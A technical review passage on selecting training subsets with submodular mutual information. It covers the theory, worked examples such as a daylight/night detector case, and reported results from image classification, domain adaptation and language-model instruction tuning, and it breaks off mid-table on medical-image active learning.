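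The proofs don't cover COM, because its underlying function is submodular only for certain pairs of sets, while an entropy is submodular for all pairs. The 2026 paper does cover a different function, a concave function of a weighted count with integer weights. There may still be other variables whose mutual information equals COM.

LogDetMI has its Gaussian interpretation at η = 1, but a larger η can make the score undefined. For the two unrelated candidates that each have a similarity of 0.7 to a single query, the pair's score is −ln(1 − 0.98η²), which has no real value once η exceeds about 1.01.

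Negative similarities are a more common problem. With them, adding an example can lower the facility-location function. Adding a discrete random variable to a set never lowers its joint entropy, so a function that decreases in this way cannot be the joint entropy of discrete variables. Gradient similarities can be negative, so scores based on them have the Shannon interpretation only after clipping or rescaling, which changes the variables.

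### The error of the trained model

A subset can score close to the maximum and still be poor. In the earlier example, the near-duplicates a and b reach 86% of the best FLQMI score, above the 75% that the greedy bound guarantees for a budget of two. However, they leave one of the two queries without a good match. *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* adds that submodular coverage does not preserve rare behaviour unless the pool or the score represents it explicitly.

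Some submodular scores do predict accuracy. In *How Much Is a Dataset Worth?*, Bilmes, Bhatt and Das (2026) compared how well six functions predicted the test performance of models trained on different subsets. Facility location did best across several datasets, including ImageNet-1K, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Every subset there was perfectly class-balanced, and models trained on small subsets with high scores outperformed models trained on large subsets with low scores at every training budget. This is good evidence that facility location measures general quality, but the function had no query set, so the result does not show that SMI predicts performance on a target group.

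The same experiments also show that maximising a score can make it a less reliable predictor of performance. The Vendi Score, which measures a set's diversity by the entropy of the eigenvalues of its similarity matrix, predicted test performance over a moderate range. But when Bilmes and colleagues optimised it directly, subsets with very high scores performed worse than their scores suggested. Random subsets would not have revealed this, because those of the same size had nearly identical scores and performance. Beck and colleagues did not test subsets chosen by maximising the scores in their simulations, so the correlations they found may also weaken under optimisation.

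The true value of a training set may not be submodular. Any submodular function that is zero for the empty set scores two examples together no higher than the sum of their separate scores. Zhang, Wang and Li (2026), in *Pick the Mixture, Not the Samples*, measured the actual improvement from fine-tuning language models on parts of an instruction-tuning pool. Examples from the same skill domain, such as mathematics or code, tended to be redundant, but examples from different domains were often worth more together than the sum of their separate values. Zhang and colleagues therefore first choose how many examples to take from each domain and then rank the examples within it. This outperformed eight other methods, including facility location. The result is compatible with the ImageNet-1K experiment of Bilmes and colleagues, who fixed the mix of classes before comparing subsets and so did not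 use the score to choose it.

A more basic difficulty is that an excellent subset can exist without anyone being able to identify it. *Power and Limits of Subset Selection in Statistical Estimation* (Barak-Pelleg and Berend, 2026) studies a teacher who knows the true mean of a distribution and picks k values from a random sample of n, which a learner averages to estimate the mean. If the distribution has enough probability density near its mean, and k grows more slowly than the cube root of n, the best choice has an error of roughly k!/n^k. For three values out of 1,000 this is about six billionths, while the average of all 1,000 values typically has an error of about 0.03 if their standard deviation is 1. There are 166 million ways to choose three values, so some of their averages are bound to fall extremely close to the mean, but the teacher can recognise them only by already knowing the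 mean.

Inane, Haghifam and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Faithful Data Selection*, an October 2026 paper, prove a limit for selectors without such knowledge. The selector sees n training examples and v validation examples, all drawn independently from the same distribution, and keeps a fraction r < 1/3 of the training examples. For every sufficiently large n and every v, there is a set of classification problems with two properties:

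- A particular learning algorithm has an error that approaches zero as n grows, both when it trains on all the data and when it trains on the best subset of the allowed size.
- For every combination of a selector and a learning algorithm, at least one of the problems leads to an expected error of at least

[r (1/3 − r)² / 264] × n / (n + v).

The result holds even with unlimited computing power. The error can approach zero only if the validation set becomes many times larger than the training set.

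The proof uses about n rare subpopulations, where n is the number of training examples, and each subpopulation has its own label. Known constraints link the labels, so about a third of them determine the rest. The subpopulations form small groups, and the test depends on only one subpopulation in each group. Someone who knew which subpopulations the test depends on could keep just the examples needed to work out their labels. The selector usually lacks this information, so it would have to preserve all the labels, which takes about as much information as n/3 examples hold. It may keep fewer than n/3 examples, so some information is lost.

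The limit is numerically weak. At r = 0.1 and with no validation set, the guaranteed error is about 2 × 10⁻⁵, or two mistakes in 100,000 predictions, and no other value of r raises it noticeably. The constructed problem at r = 0.1 has 2³⁵ classes, about 34 billion. The theorem therefore rules out a selector that works on every problem, but it does not show that selection loses much accuracy on ordinary photographs or text.

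Inane and colleagues also note that a validation set of about rn/ε² examples, ignoring constant factors, is enough to find a subset whose error is within ε of the best. With r = 0.1 and ε = 0.01, that is about 1,000 times the size of the training set. The selector would also have to train a model on every possible subset and compare the models.

Like the validation set, a query set indicates what matters at test time. If it is a small random sample from the same distribution as the pool, n/(n + v) stays close to 1 and the queries barely weaken the lower bound. Often, though, people pick the queries deliberately, for example from images on which a detector fails. These queries bring in outside knowledge, so the theorem does not directly apply, and the result depends on how well they represent the real target.

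Because of this limit, Inane and colleagues propose a different goal, faithfulness, which means that training on the subset should produce nearly the same model as training on all the data. They measure the difference between the average gradients of the subset and the full data during training. This difference is not submodular, so the greedy guarantee does not apply, and they reduce it by swapping examples one pair at a time. For one network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small images, the estimated difference at a budget of 10% had a correlation of 0.98 with the loss in accuracy. Much of that correlation probably comes from one very poor method, whose subsets had by far the largest differences. The relation is weaker among the better methods. Subsets chosen with a graph-cut function had a gradient difference more than four times that of random subsets, yet a slightly higher accuracy, 72.6%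 against 71.7%.

Faithfulness to the whole pool is also useful only for some purposes. Someone who selects night-time photographs to repair a detector wants the new model to differ from one trained on that pool, where such photographs are rare.

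## Selecting data to match a target distribution

When the target data differ from the pool, the selector needs information about the target, usually supplied as a query set. Suppose a team is adapting an object detector for a city where 70% of the camera images are taken in daylight and 30% at night. The team collects ten photographs from the city and looks for training data that resemble them. A random draw of ten contains exactly seven daylight photographs only 27% of the time, so the query set will probably not match the target proportions. If some queries are also mislabelled, selection based on their gradients will favour the wrong examples.

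### Closeness to the queries and equality of distributions

SMI measures how close the selected examples are to the queries, so even a query set with exactly the target's mix does not ensure that the selection has that mix. Suppose the ten queries are seven daylight and three night photographs, the pool has plenty of both, and the budget is ten photographs. Each daylight candidate has a similarity of 0.8 to every daylight query, each night candidate has a similarity of 0.9 to every night query, and similarities between the two kinds are zero.

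GCMI adds up similarities. Without the constant 2λ, a daylight candidate scores 7 × 0.8 = 5.6 and a night candidate 3 × 0.9 = 2.7, so the greedy algorithm selects ten daylight photographs. With FLQMI and η = 1, it first selects a daylight photograph, for a gain of 6.4, and then a night photograph, for a gain of 3.6. After that, no candidate can improve any query's best match, and only the second term of the score still grows. Another daylight photograph adds 0.8 and another night photograph adds 0.9, so the remaining eight picks are all night photographs.

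The alternative is to choose the subset whose distribution is closest to that of the queries. One measure of closeness is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, Σ P(x) ln [P(x) / S(x)], where P is the target's share of each kind of example and S is the subset's. It is zero when the shares are equal and infinite when the subset lacks a kind that the target contains. Another is the Wasserstein distance from optimal transport theory, which is the least average distance that mass must be moved to turn one distribution into the other. For example, if photographs of the same kind are zero apart and daylight and night photographs are one unit apart, the Wasserstein distance is the difference between the target's and the subset's shares of daylight photographs.

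| Rule | Daylight | Night | KL divergence | Wasserstein distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCMI | 10 | 0 | infinite | 0.3 |
| FLQMI, η = 1 | 1 | 9 | 1.03 | 0.6 |
| COM, η = 1, square root | 9 | 1 | 0.15 | 0.2 |
| Minimise either distance | 7 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

A simple distance shows what GCMI leaves out. Let m_A be the average vector of the subset and m_Q that of the queries. Then

‖m_A − m_Q‖² = ‖m_A‖² + ‖m_Q‖² − 2 m_A · m_Q.

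The middle term does not affect the selection because the queries are fixed. With inner products as similarities and a fixed budget, the last term is GCMI up to a constant factor. GCMI lacks the first term, which grows when the selected examples resemble one another. Suppose all daylight photographs share one unit vector and all night photographs share another at right angles to it. If a fraction a of the subset is daylight photographs, the squared distance is 2(a − 0.7)², which is smallest at 70%, the queries' daylight share. GCMI is proportional to 0.7a + 0.3(1 − a), which is largest at 100%.

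A team that only wants to improve a detector's performance at night can use night photographs alone as queries. Matching the target distribution makes more sense when the selected subset is the whole training set for a task.

*A Critical Look at Targeted Instruction Selection* (Nayak, Rodriguez-Diaz and colleagues, 2026) gives a theoretical reason for matching. It bounds the trained model's loss on test data by a sum that includes the Wasserstein distance between the selected subset and the queries, the distance between the queries and the test data, and the training loss on the subset. Another term is small only if some subset of the pool yields a model that does well on all three of that subset, the queries and the test data. Only the first distance depends directly on how well the selector matches the queries, so a closely matched subset can still fail if its examples are noisy or the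 pool lacks the skills the task needs.

The theorem requires, among other things, a bounded and symmetric loss, which excludes the cross-entropy loss used to train language models. For 90% confidence in a three-dimensional space, it also requires more than 3.2 million queries times an unspecified constant, and this number grows exponentially with the dimension. The theorem motivates distance matching but does not guarantee anything about a real selection with a few hundred queries.

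### Repairing two weak classes

In 2021, Kothawade and colleagues tested whether SMI could help repair a model trained on too few examples of some classes, using CIFAR-10 and MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. For each run they picked two of the ten classes at random and built a small labelled training set in which these were scarce. A large part of the remaining data served as the unlabelled pool. They trained a base model until its training accuracy passed 99%, selected images from the pool using cosine similarities between gradients, added the true labels and retrained. The network was a ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10 and the smaller LeNet for MNIST.

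The query sets had 10 images for CIFAR-10 and 6 for MNIST, with budgets of 400 and 70. The base model averaged 11.2% accuracy on the two target classes of CIFAR-10 and 42.2% over all ten classes. On MNIST the figures were 52.8% and 86.8%. The table gives the gains in percentage points, averaged over ten runs.

| Method | Uses the queries? | CIFAR-10, target | CIFAR-10, overall | MNIST, target | MNIST, overall |
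|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | No | 2.75 | 1.43 | 1.08 | −0.03 |
| Uncertainty sampling | No | 3.95 | 2.03 | 7.56 | 1.18 |
| BADGE | No | 7.25 | 2.38 | 6.70 | 1.66 |
| Targeted uncertainty | Yes | 10.45 | 2.99 | 6.21 | 1.61 |
| Total pairwise distance | No | 10.65 | 1.90 | 20.52 | 3.92 |
| Log-determinant | No | 11.85 | 1.20 | 13.29 | 1.89 |
| GLISTER | No | 12.10 | 2.27 | 14.56 | 2.27 |
| Facility location | No | 15.30 | 2.63 | 15.03 | 2.41 |
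| Graph cut | No | 15.90 | 1.79 | 10.94 | 1.16 |
| GLISTER-TSS | Yes | 16.50 | 1.78 | 22.90 | 4.05 |
| FLVMI | Yes | 17.10 | 2.28 | 21.21 | 3.83 |
| GCMI | Yes | 17.60 | 1.48 | 29.38 | 5.21 |
| GCMI with a diversity term | Yes | 18.20 | 3.74 | 31.28 | 4.21 |
| FLQMI | Yes | 20.20 | 1.70 | 34.36 | 5.14 |
| LogDetMI | Yes | 26.50 | 2.21 | 28.04 | 5.26 |

BADGE is an active-learning method that favours uncertain and varied examples. GLISTER chooses examples that should lower the loss on a validation set, and GLISTER-TSS uses the query set as the validation set. Targeted uncertainty multiplies the model's uncertainty about an image by the image's similarity to the queries.

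On CIFAR-10, LogDetMI beat GLISTER-TSS, the best target-aware baseline, by 10 points, but two other SMI functions, GCMI and FLVMI, beat GLISTER-TSS by only 1.1 and 0.6 points. On MNIST, FLVMI did worse than GLISTER-TSS. The best SMI function also depended on the dataset, with LogDetMI first on CIFAR-10 but fourth on MNIST. The published results have no error bars, so gaps of a point or less mean little.

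The gains are large partly because the starting accuracies were low. The base model had seen so few images of the target classes that it rarely predicted them, and when accuracy is only 11.2%, adding almost any sizeable set of correctly labelled images from those classes can raise it steeply. The same 400 images would help a model already at 80% far less. Even after gaining 26.5 points, the LogDetMI model reached only 37.7% on the target classes, while ordinary classifiers trained on the full CIFAR-10 training set exceed 90%. The experiment is therefore good evidence that SMI finds examples of a scarce class, but only weak evidence of how much it would improve a competent model.

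Although overall accuracy rose by 2.21 points, accuracy on the eight non-target classes must have fallen, from an average of about 50% to about 46%. The two target classes make up a fifth of the CIFAR-10 test set, so their gain of 26.5 points would alone have raised overall accuracy by 5.3 points. FLQMI lowered accuracy on the other eight classes by about 3 points. GCMI with a diversity term left their accuracy practically unchanged, so it is the safer choice for someone who cares about all ten classes.

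### Adapting to a new domain

*ORIENT* (Karanam, Killamsetty and colleagues, 2022) applied SMI to supervised domain adaptation, where a model learns from many labelled examples of a source domain, such as product photographs, and a few labelled examples of a target domain, such as webcam images. The source examples are already labelled, so selection saves training time rather than labelling costs.

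Their procedure starts with a random 30% of the source data. After every 20 epochs of training it computes last-layer gradients for all source and target examples and replaces the subset with the one that maximises SMI with the target examples. The subset therefore changes as the model learns. Karanam and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on two collections of photographs of everyday objects:

- Office-31 has 4,110 images in 31 categories and three domains. The query set had two target images per category.
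- Office-Home has 10,812 images in 65 categories and four domains. The query set was about 20% of the target domain.

They combined selection with cross-entropy and with two losses designed for domain adaptation. CCSA pulls together images of the same class from both domains, and d-SNE concentrates on the closest pair of different classes and the farthest pair of the same class. The table gives accuracy in per cent with FLQMI as the score, averaged over the six source–target pairs of Office-31 and the twelve of Office-Home.

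| Collection and loss | All source data | Random 30% | FLQMI 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office-31, cross-entropy | 77.3 | 66.8 | 77.0 |
| Office-31, CCSA | 75.0 | 71.5 | 74.7 |
| Office-31, d-SNE | 74.0 | 71.7 | 74.5 |
| Office-Home, cross-entropy | 58.3 | 48.9 | 58.8 |
| Office-Home, CCSA | 57.4 | 55.1 | 60.5 |
| Office-Home, d-SNE | 57.8 | 55.1 | 57.8 |

FLQMI subsets matched or nearly matched the full source data in every row. They beat random subsets by about ten points with cross-entropy but by only three to five with the adaptation losses. This is probably because CCSA and d-SNE already align the domains, so the choice of source examples matters less.

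Training on the selected subset was about three times faster than on the full source data, but training on a random 30% was practically as fast. With d-SNE on one Office-31 pair, training took 11.57 hours on the full data, 3.49 on the random subset and 3.55 with FLQMI, so selection added about four minutes. The benefit of selection was higher accuracy. With a 10% subset, FLQMI averaged 67% accuracy on Office-31 with d-SNE, compared with 58% for random choice and 74% for the full data.

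GCMI did much worse. With cross-entropy, it scored below the random subset on all six Office-31 pairs, averaging 54% against 66.8%. On artificial data, it picked tight clusters of very similar points, as one would expect, since it doesn't penalize redundancy.

Karanam and colleagues also showed that three earlier selection methods maximise SMI functions or close relatives of them when their validation set comes from the target domain:

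- GLISTER estimates how one training step on the subset would change the loss on each query. For a hinge, logistic or perceptron loss, the result is a concave function of the query's total gradient similarity to the subset, which is COM with η = 0. With a hinge loss, for example, a query stops contributing once its loss has reached zero.
- GRADMATCH makes the average gradient of the subset match that of the queries. When all examples have equal weight, this is the squared distance between averages from the daylight example, so it combines GCMI with a penalty for similarity within the subset.
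- CRAIG, in a version adapted to use the queries, maximises the sum of each query's best match in the subset. This is FLQMI with η = 0.

The last equivalence has a practical consequence. Without the η term, FLQMI stops rewarding new examples once every query has its best available match.

### Selecting instruction data for language models

Instruction tuning fine-tunes a language model on pairs of instructions and responses. Zhao and colleagues select such pairs in three steps. They first train the model briefly on a random 5% of the pool and save four checkpoints, from which they compute compressed gradients for every candidate and query. A greedy algorithm then maximises

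Σ_{i∈A} Σ_{j∈Q} I_ij − λ Σ_{i≠i'∈A} w_ii',

where I_ij is the gradient similarity between a candidate and a query and w_ii' that between two candidates. In the third step, the briefly trained model writes new examples, and up to ten of these go into the training set to cover directions that the selected examples miss.

The objective is GCMI with the penalty for redundancy restored. Because the gradients have unit length, setting the penalty weight λ to |Q| / (2k) makes maximising the objective equivalent to minimising the squared distance between the average gradients of the subset and the queries, apart from the effect of compressing the gradients. This gives λ ≈ 0.04 for 100 queries and a budget of 1,350. Zhao and colleagues tuned λ instead of deriving it, and found that a small value worked best, although accuracy varied by only 1.1 points over a fifty-fold range of λ. With the penalty,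 adding an example can lower the score, so the 63% guarantee does not apply.

They tested the method on three models and three benchmarks: MMLU (multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects), TyDiQA (questions in nine languages) and BBH (hard reasoning tasks). The main baseline was LESS, a 2024 method that scores each candidate separately by gradient similarity to the queries and takes the top scorers. Every selected subset was 0.5% of the pool.

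| Model and benchmark | Random | LESS | Zhao and colleagues | Full pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, MMLU | 45.0 | 45.2 | 47.9 | 51.6 |
| Llama-2-7B, TyDiQA | 48.4 | 50.2 | 52.3 | 54.0 |
| Llama-2-7B, BBH | 35.7 | 38.3 | 40.1 | 43.2 |
| Mistral-7B, MMLU | 57.0 | 58.8 | 60.4 | 60.4 |
| Mistral-7B, TyDiQA | 53.9 | 55.3 | 57.5 | 57.7 |
| Mistral-7B, BBH | 51.5 | 52.4 | 53.2 | 53.0 |
| Llama-3-8B, MMLU | 67.0 | 67.5 | 68.3 | 70.4 |
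| Llama-3-8B, TyDiQA | 67.1 | 67.7 | 68.7 | 70.7 |
| Llama-3-8B, BBH | 62.3 | 62.9 | 63.9 | 65.6 |

The method beat random selection in all nine cases, by 2.7 points on average. The advantage was smallest, at 1.5 points, on the strongest model, Mistral-7B, where a random 0.5% of the data already came within four points of the full pool and left little to gain. Most of the improvement came from the penalty. With Llama-2-7B on MMLU, selecting the top-scoring examples gave 45.9%, the graph-cut objective raised this to 47.4%, and adding the synthetic examples raised it to 47.9%.

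Zhao and colleagues emphasise that their method's lead over LESS grows as the budget shrinks. On MMLU it grows from 0.9 points at a 5% budget to 2.7 at 0.5%, but the method's lead over random selection falls from 4.6 points to 2.9. The gap with LESS widens because LESS's own lead over random selection falls further, from 3.7 points to 0.2.

They also replaced their objective with facility location, which did worse than taking the top scorers. Facility location gave no useful gains after about ten picks, so the rest of the selection was effectively random. FLQMI behaves the same way when η = 0, which suggests that a score based only on coverage is a poor fit when the budget is much larger than the number of queries.

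### Greedy Information Projection

Dong, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning the Query Space*, derive a selection method called Greedy Information Projection from mutual information between Gaussian variables. Each candidate has an embedding, a vector of unit length, and the columns of a matrix F_A are the embeddings of the selected candidates. The columns of a second matrix, Q, are query directions. Multiplying both by the same random Gaussian vector Z, the "probe", gives two groups of jointly Gaussian variables, QᵀZ and F_AᵀZ. The objective is to maximise the mutual information between them,

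I = ½ ln [ det(QᵀQ) det(F_AᵀF_A) / det Σ ],

where Σ is the covariance matrix of both groups together. This is half of LogDetMI with η = 1 and inner products as similarities. The data themselves need not be Gaussian, because the randomness comes entirely from the probe.

Maximising I is the same as minimising the volume of the query directions that the selected embeddings leave unexplained. Dong and colleagues replace this volume with a sum of squared lengths, which is easier to compute, and reduce it greedily. Their algorithm starts with a score for each candidate and doesn't need Q itself. It picks the candidate with the largest squared score, then subtracts from every other candidate's score the part that the pick explains, which is that candidate's similarity to the pick times the pick's score.

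Suppose candidate a has a score of 16, its near-duplicate b has 15 and an unrelated candidate c has 10. The similarity to a is 0.98 for b and 0.1 for c. After the algorithm picks a, the score of b drops to 15 − 15.7 = −0.7 and that of c to 8.4, so the algorithm picks c next. One rule can thus favour both quality and diversity. But the rule squares the scores, so a candidate with a large negative score can also be picked. If b had started with 6, its new score would be −9.7, and the algorithm would pick this poor near-duplicate ahead of c. This makes sense in geometry, where a projection can give a vector a negative weight, but ordinary training cannot subtract an example.

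The word "query" is also used loosely here, because only the pretraining experiments used a separate target distribution (10,000 passages from Wikipedia). In the fine-tuning experiments, the scores came either from GPT-4o, which rated each example for coherence, accuracy, helpfulness and difficulty, or from each example's total similarity to the rest of the pool.

Dong and colleagues chose 512 or 1,000 of the 52,000 examples in the Alpaca instruction-tuning dataset and trained Mistral-7B, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B on them. The subsets outperformed the full dataset in seven of nine combinations of model and benchmark, but much of this is due to the dataset rather than the selection method. On MT-Bench, where another model grades answers to open-ended questions from 1 to 10, 1,000 random examples also beat the full dataset on all three models. With Qwen3-4B, the full dataset scored 6.69, the random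 examples 7.59 and the best of the four selected subsets 7.78. The improvement over random examples was clearer on BBH with Qwen3-8B, at 80.5% against 72.3%, but it was only 0.3 points with Mistral-7B.

On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the results with the GPT-4o ratings were:

| Model | Random, 2.5% | Selected, 2.5% | Random, 20% | Selected, 20% | Full data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
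| Mistral-7B | 37.8 | 43.0 | 46.7 | 47.5 | 52.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 78.3 | 81.6 | 81.7 | 83.2 | 82.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 78.2 | 84.3 | 87.3 | 88.8 | 87.6 |

The advantage over random selection was three to six points at a budget of 2.5% but at most 1.6 points at 20%. LESS scored 70.0% on Qwen3-32B at the 2.5% budget, which was worse than random selection.

The gains in pretraining were smaller. With 0.8 billion tokens and a model of 411 million parameters, the average score on seven benchmarks was 36.1% for the method and 34.5% for randomly selected text. With 1.6 billion tokens, the averages were 39.0% and 37.6%.

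### Choosing the function during training

All these methods require someone to choose a submodular function in advance, although the best one varies by dataset. *Bandit Guided Submodular Curriculum for Adaptive Subset Selection* (Chanda, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) introduces OnlineSubmod, an algorithm that chooses the function during training. It treats the choice as a multi-armed bandit problem, in which a player repeatedly picks among options with unknown rewards. The options are functions such as facility location, graph cut and log-determinant, along with SMI versions. For each batch of training data, the algorithm uses gradients to estimate how much each function's selected subset would reduce the loss on a few validation examples. It usually applies the function with the largest estimate, but sometimes picks one at random. The model then trains on the selected subset.

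At step t, the algorithm chooses at random with probability t / (t + λ)^π, where λ and π are settings of the schedule. The theorem in the main text, which bounds how far the algorithm falls behind the best function, assumes that π is below 1 and λ is small. Under these assumptions, the formula soon exceeds 1, so every choice would then be random. The best setting in the experiments was π = 1.5, which makes random choices rarer over time.

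Chanda and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B in batches of 16 examples. OnlineSubmod kept half of each batch and used two random validation examples for each estimate. It averaged 49.6% on MMLU, compared with 47.8% for GREATS, the strongest competitor, which picks examples directly by their estimated effect on validation loss. On TyDiQA, OnlineSubmod scored 55.9% and GREATS 55.7%.

The comparison includes neither a random half of each batch nor the full batch, so the benefit of selection is unclear. Selection also saves little computing time in this setting. The greedy step takes 0.8 milliseconds, but it needs gradients for the whole batch, including the examples it drops, and computing them takes 630 milliseconds. The method would therefore have to improve accuracy to be worthwhile, and the baseline that takes the least computation is a random half of each batch.

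### When random selection does as well

Independent comparisons suggest that the advantage over random selection depends on the budget, the pool and how closely the pool already resembles the target.

Nayak and colleagues separated two choices that most methods combine, how to represent the examples and which algorithm to select them with. They trained Llama-2-7B on 500 to 10,000 examples from the Tulu V2 pool and tested it on five tasks. Random subsets often matched or beat popular methods, especially at larger budgets and on TyDiQA and MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Selection helped more at small budgets, where a round-robin algorithm tended to do best. It goes through the queries in turn and takes the closest remaining candidate for each. In the daylight example, it selects seven daylight and three night photographs, which exactly matches the mix of the queries.

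The "doubly greedy" rule was the weakest, doing worse than the others on three of the five tasks. It scores each candidate by its best match among the queries and takes the top scorers. This score is the second term of FLQMI, and in the daylight example the rule would choose ten night photographs. Nayak and colleagues describe all these algorithms as approximately minimising a distance to the query set, but for this one the approximation can be very poor.

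Nayak and colleagues also tested whether closeness to the queries predicts success. They ranked the pool by distance, cut the ranking into ten bands and trained a separate model on 500 examples from each band. With gradients as the representation, models trained on closer bands had a lower loss on the queries in all five tasks and better test performance in four. With two kinds of embeddings, the relation was weak. But on four of the five tasks, the closest band according to one of the embeddings gave better test scores than the closest band according to gradients, despite a much higher query loss. When they switched the pool to Dolci Instruct, no algorithm had a consistent advantage, and embeddings did as well as gradients or better.

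A second theorem by Nayak and colleagues gives an upper limit on how much better the closest possible subset can be than a random one. The limit is lower when the pool already resembles the queries. It also falls as the budget grows, but too slowly to explain their experiments. In the 8,192 dimensions they use for gradients, the main term falls by less than 0.04% between 500 and 10,000 examples. They suggest that the gradients effectively occupy far fewer dimensions, which would make the term fall faster.

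The second part of the theorem, which concerns how closely the pool resembles the target, fits the evidence better. *Train on Validation (ToV)* (2025) reports that its strategies gave significantly lower test loss than random selection in instruction tuning, but only a small improvement when the pool and the target both came from Slim Orca.

Pandia, Misra and Ettinger (2026), in *Rethinking Data Selection*, studied a case where the target distribution is that of the full dataset. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B and OLMo 2 7B on subsets of three question-answering datasets, using between 1% and 75% of each. Random selection was competitive with five methods that favour difficult examples and often beat them. To find out why, they grouped the examples into clusters and compared each cluster's share of the subset with its share of the full data. They measured the difference with the Jensen–Shannon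 divergence, the average KL divergence of the two distributions from their midpoint, which stays finite even when a cluster is missing from the subset. Random subsets were always the closest to the full data, and accuracy tended to be lower the further a subset was from it, with rank correlations between −0.71 and −0.90.

Pandia and colleagues then picked one example from each cluster. On the three datasets, this method mostly matched random selection. But on Tülu 3, a mixture of many kinds of tasks, it beat all the other methods at small budgets, where a random sample can easily miss parts of the mixture.

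Targeted selection also has more opportunity to help when the pool is large and unbalanced. Ivison, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Large-Scale Data Selection for Instruction Tuning*, selected 10,000 examples for each of seven tasks from pools of 200,000 and 5.8 million and trained Llama 2 7B on them. Their method, RDS+, uses the model's hidden states to compare candidates with queries and applies the round-robin rule.

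| Method | Average score, pool of 200,000 | Average score, pool of 5.8 million |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 40.9 | 40.7 |
| Random, balanced across sources | 42.2 | 41.1 |
| Highest loss under the base model | 34.2 | 30.4 |
| Medium loss under the base model | 39.4 | 38.9 |
| LESS | 44.2 | too expensive to run |
| RDS+ | 46.4 | 50.5 |

Six of the eight methods they ran on both pools, including both kinds of random selection, did worse with the larger pool, while RDS+ gained four points. On the larger pool, RDS+ beat balanced random selection by 9.4 points, although each RDS+ score comes from a single training run. Nearly two thirds of that lead came from GSM8K, where RDS+ scored 33.9 against 16.5, and AlpacaEval, a test of open-ended chat, where it scored 53.5 against 29.0. On MMLU and BBH the lead was under three points.

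## Selecting data for class balance: quotas and strata

In a class-balanced training set, every class has the same share of the data, so a team can specify this target without a query set. If the pool already has labels, the team can get close to balance by drawing the same number of examples from each class until the rare classes run out. If the pool is unlabelled, the team must first find the rare examples, and researchers have applied submodular mutual information to this search. A team that shrinks the majority class must decide which of its examples to keep, and researchers have used mutual information between data rows to make that choice.

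### Searching for rare classes

*SIMILAR* (Kothawade, Killamsetty and colleagues, 2021) describes an active-learning framework for pools that are unbalanced, redundant or partly irrelevant. For rare classes, the query set is a handful of labelled images from those classes. The method repeats the earlier procedure of greedy SMI selection, labelling and retraining over several rounds, training the model from scratch each time.

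In the CIFAR-10 experiment, five randomly chosen classes were rare. The model started with 125 labelled images, and each round added 125 from a pool of 16,500. The main text gives a ratio of ten frequent images to one rare image, which fits the size of the pool (300 images from each rare class and 3,000 from each frequent one), but an appendix table gives 20. At ten to one, a random batch of 125 contains about 11 rare images. The query set had 25 images, five from each rare class. The MNIST experiment used a ratio of 20. For ImageNet, shrunk to 32 × 32 pixels, half of the 1,000 classes were rare, the ratio was five, and each round selected 25,000 images from about 664,000.

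SMI selection beat the other active-learning methods by roughly 10 to 18 points in average accuracy on the rare classes and by 5 to 10 points overall. FLQMI and LogDetMI did best, and GCMI did worse with or without a diversity term. On ImageNet, FLQMI did best, probably because it was the only SMI function that did not require splitting the pool into 50 parts to save memory. In a smaller test on chest X-rays, the gain on pneumonia, the rare class, was 10 to 12 points.

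Part of this advantage comes from the query set. Entropy sampling and BADGE are not given information about which classes matter, so they pick fewer rare images. FISHER, an earlier method, is a better comparison because it also uses a validation set of rare examples. With the same 25 images it did worse than the SMI functions, and it needed 1,000 to match them. On MNIST, FISHER with the larger validation set selected many more rare images than FLQMI and LogDetMI but was no more accurate, so the variety of the rare images probably matters as well as their number.

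The query images are also valuable as training data. The appendix lists three images per rare class in the starting set, or 15 in all, so adding the 25 query images would nearly triple the number of rare-class training images. Training every method on them would show how much of the gain is due to selection. Kothawade and colleagues ran each experiment three times on CIFAR-10 and MNIST but only once on ImageNet.

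### Avoiding duplicates and irrelevant images

Pools made from video contain many near-identical frames. BADGE spreads out the images within a batch but can still pick copies of images from earlier rounds. Kothawade and colleagues instead maximise the conditional gain f(A | L) from adding a batch A to the labelled set L, which is small for images similar to those already labelled. They tested this on a pool of 14,000 images, made from 5,000 distinct CIFAR-10 images by including a fifth of them ten times each. The conditional versions of facility location and log-determinant selected more distinct images than the alternatives and gave accuracy 3 to 5 points higher in the later rounds. The method uses no query set, so the improvement comes from diversity and not from mutual information.

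Irrelevant images call for both a query set and a set to avoid. Let I be the labelled images that belong to the task and O the labelled images that turned out not to. The score is the conditional mutual information

I_f(A; I | O) = f(A ∪ O) + f(I ∪ O) − f(A ∪ I ∪ O) − f(O).

With facility location, each pool image contributes its capped similarity from FLVMI minus its similarity to the closest image in O, or zero if the result is negative. A pool image with similarities of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.5 to the closest images in A, I and O contributes 0.7 − 0.5 = 0.2. If its similarity to the closest image in O were 0.9, it would contribute nothing.

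In the CIFAR-10 test, eight of the ten classes belonged to the task, and the pool held 4,000 relevant and 10,000 irrelevant images. Conditional selection beat the existing methods by 5 to 10 points. Plain SMI with I as the query set did about as well as conditional selection at first, since O starts out empty, but fell 2 to 3 points behind in later rounds. Plain SMI is probably enough for a short project.

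### One query set per class

Searching only for rare classes can leave too few labelled examples of the others. *BASIL* (Kothawade, Reddy and colleagues, 2022) aims for a balanced labelled set by running a separate SMI selection for each class. The query set for class c is all the images that annotators have so far assigned to c, and each of the C classes gets B/C of the round's budget B. After the last round, the final model trains on the labelled images and the remaining unlabelled pool using semi-supervised learning.

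The BASIL experiments used two sets of medical images. Path-MNIST has nine types of tissue, and the pool had 250 images from each of four rare types and 5,000 from each of the other five. Organ-MNIST has eleven organs, and the pool had 150 images from each of four rare ones and 3,000 from each of the rest. The total budgets were 900 labels for Path-MNIST and 990 for Organ-MNIST. The table gives test accuracy in per cent, averaged over three runs, for training on the labelled images alone and for the semi-supervised method VAT+EM, which also trains the model to make stable and confident predictions on unlabelled images.

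| Dataset and training | Random | Entropy | BADGE | GCMI | FLQMI | FLVMI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Path-MNIST, labelled only | 69.4 | 70.5 | 76.6 | 78.8 | 78.5 | 77.7 |
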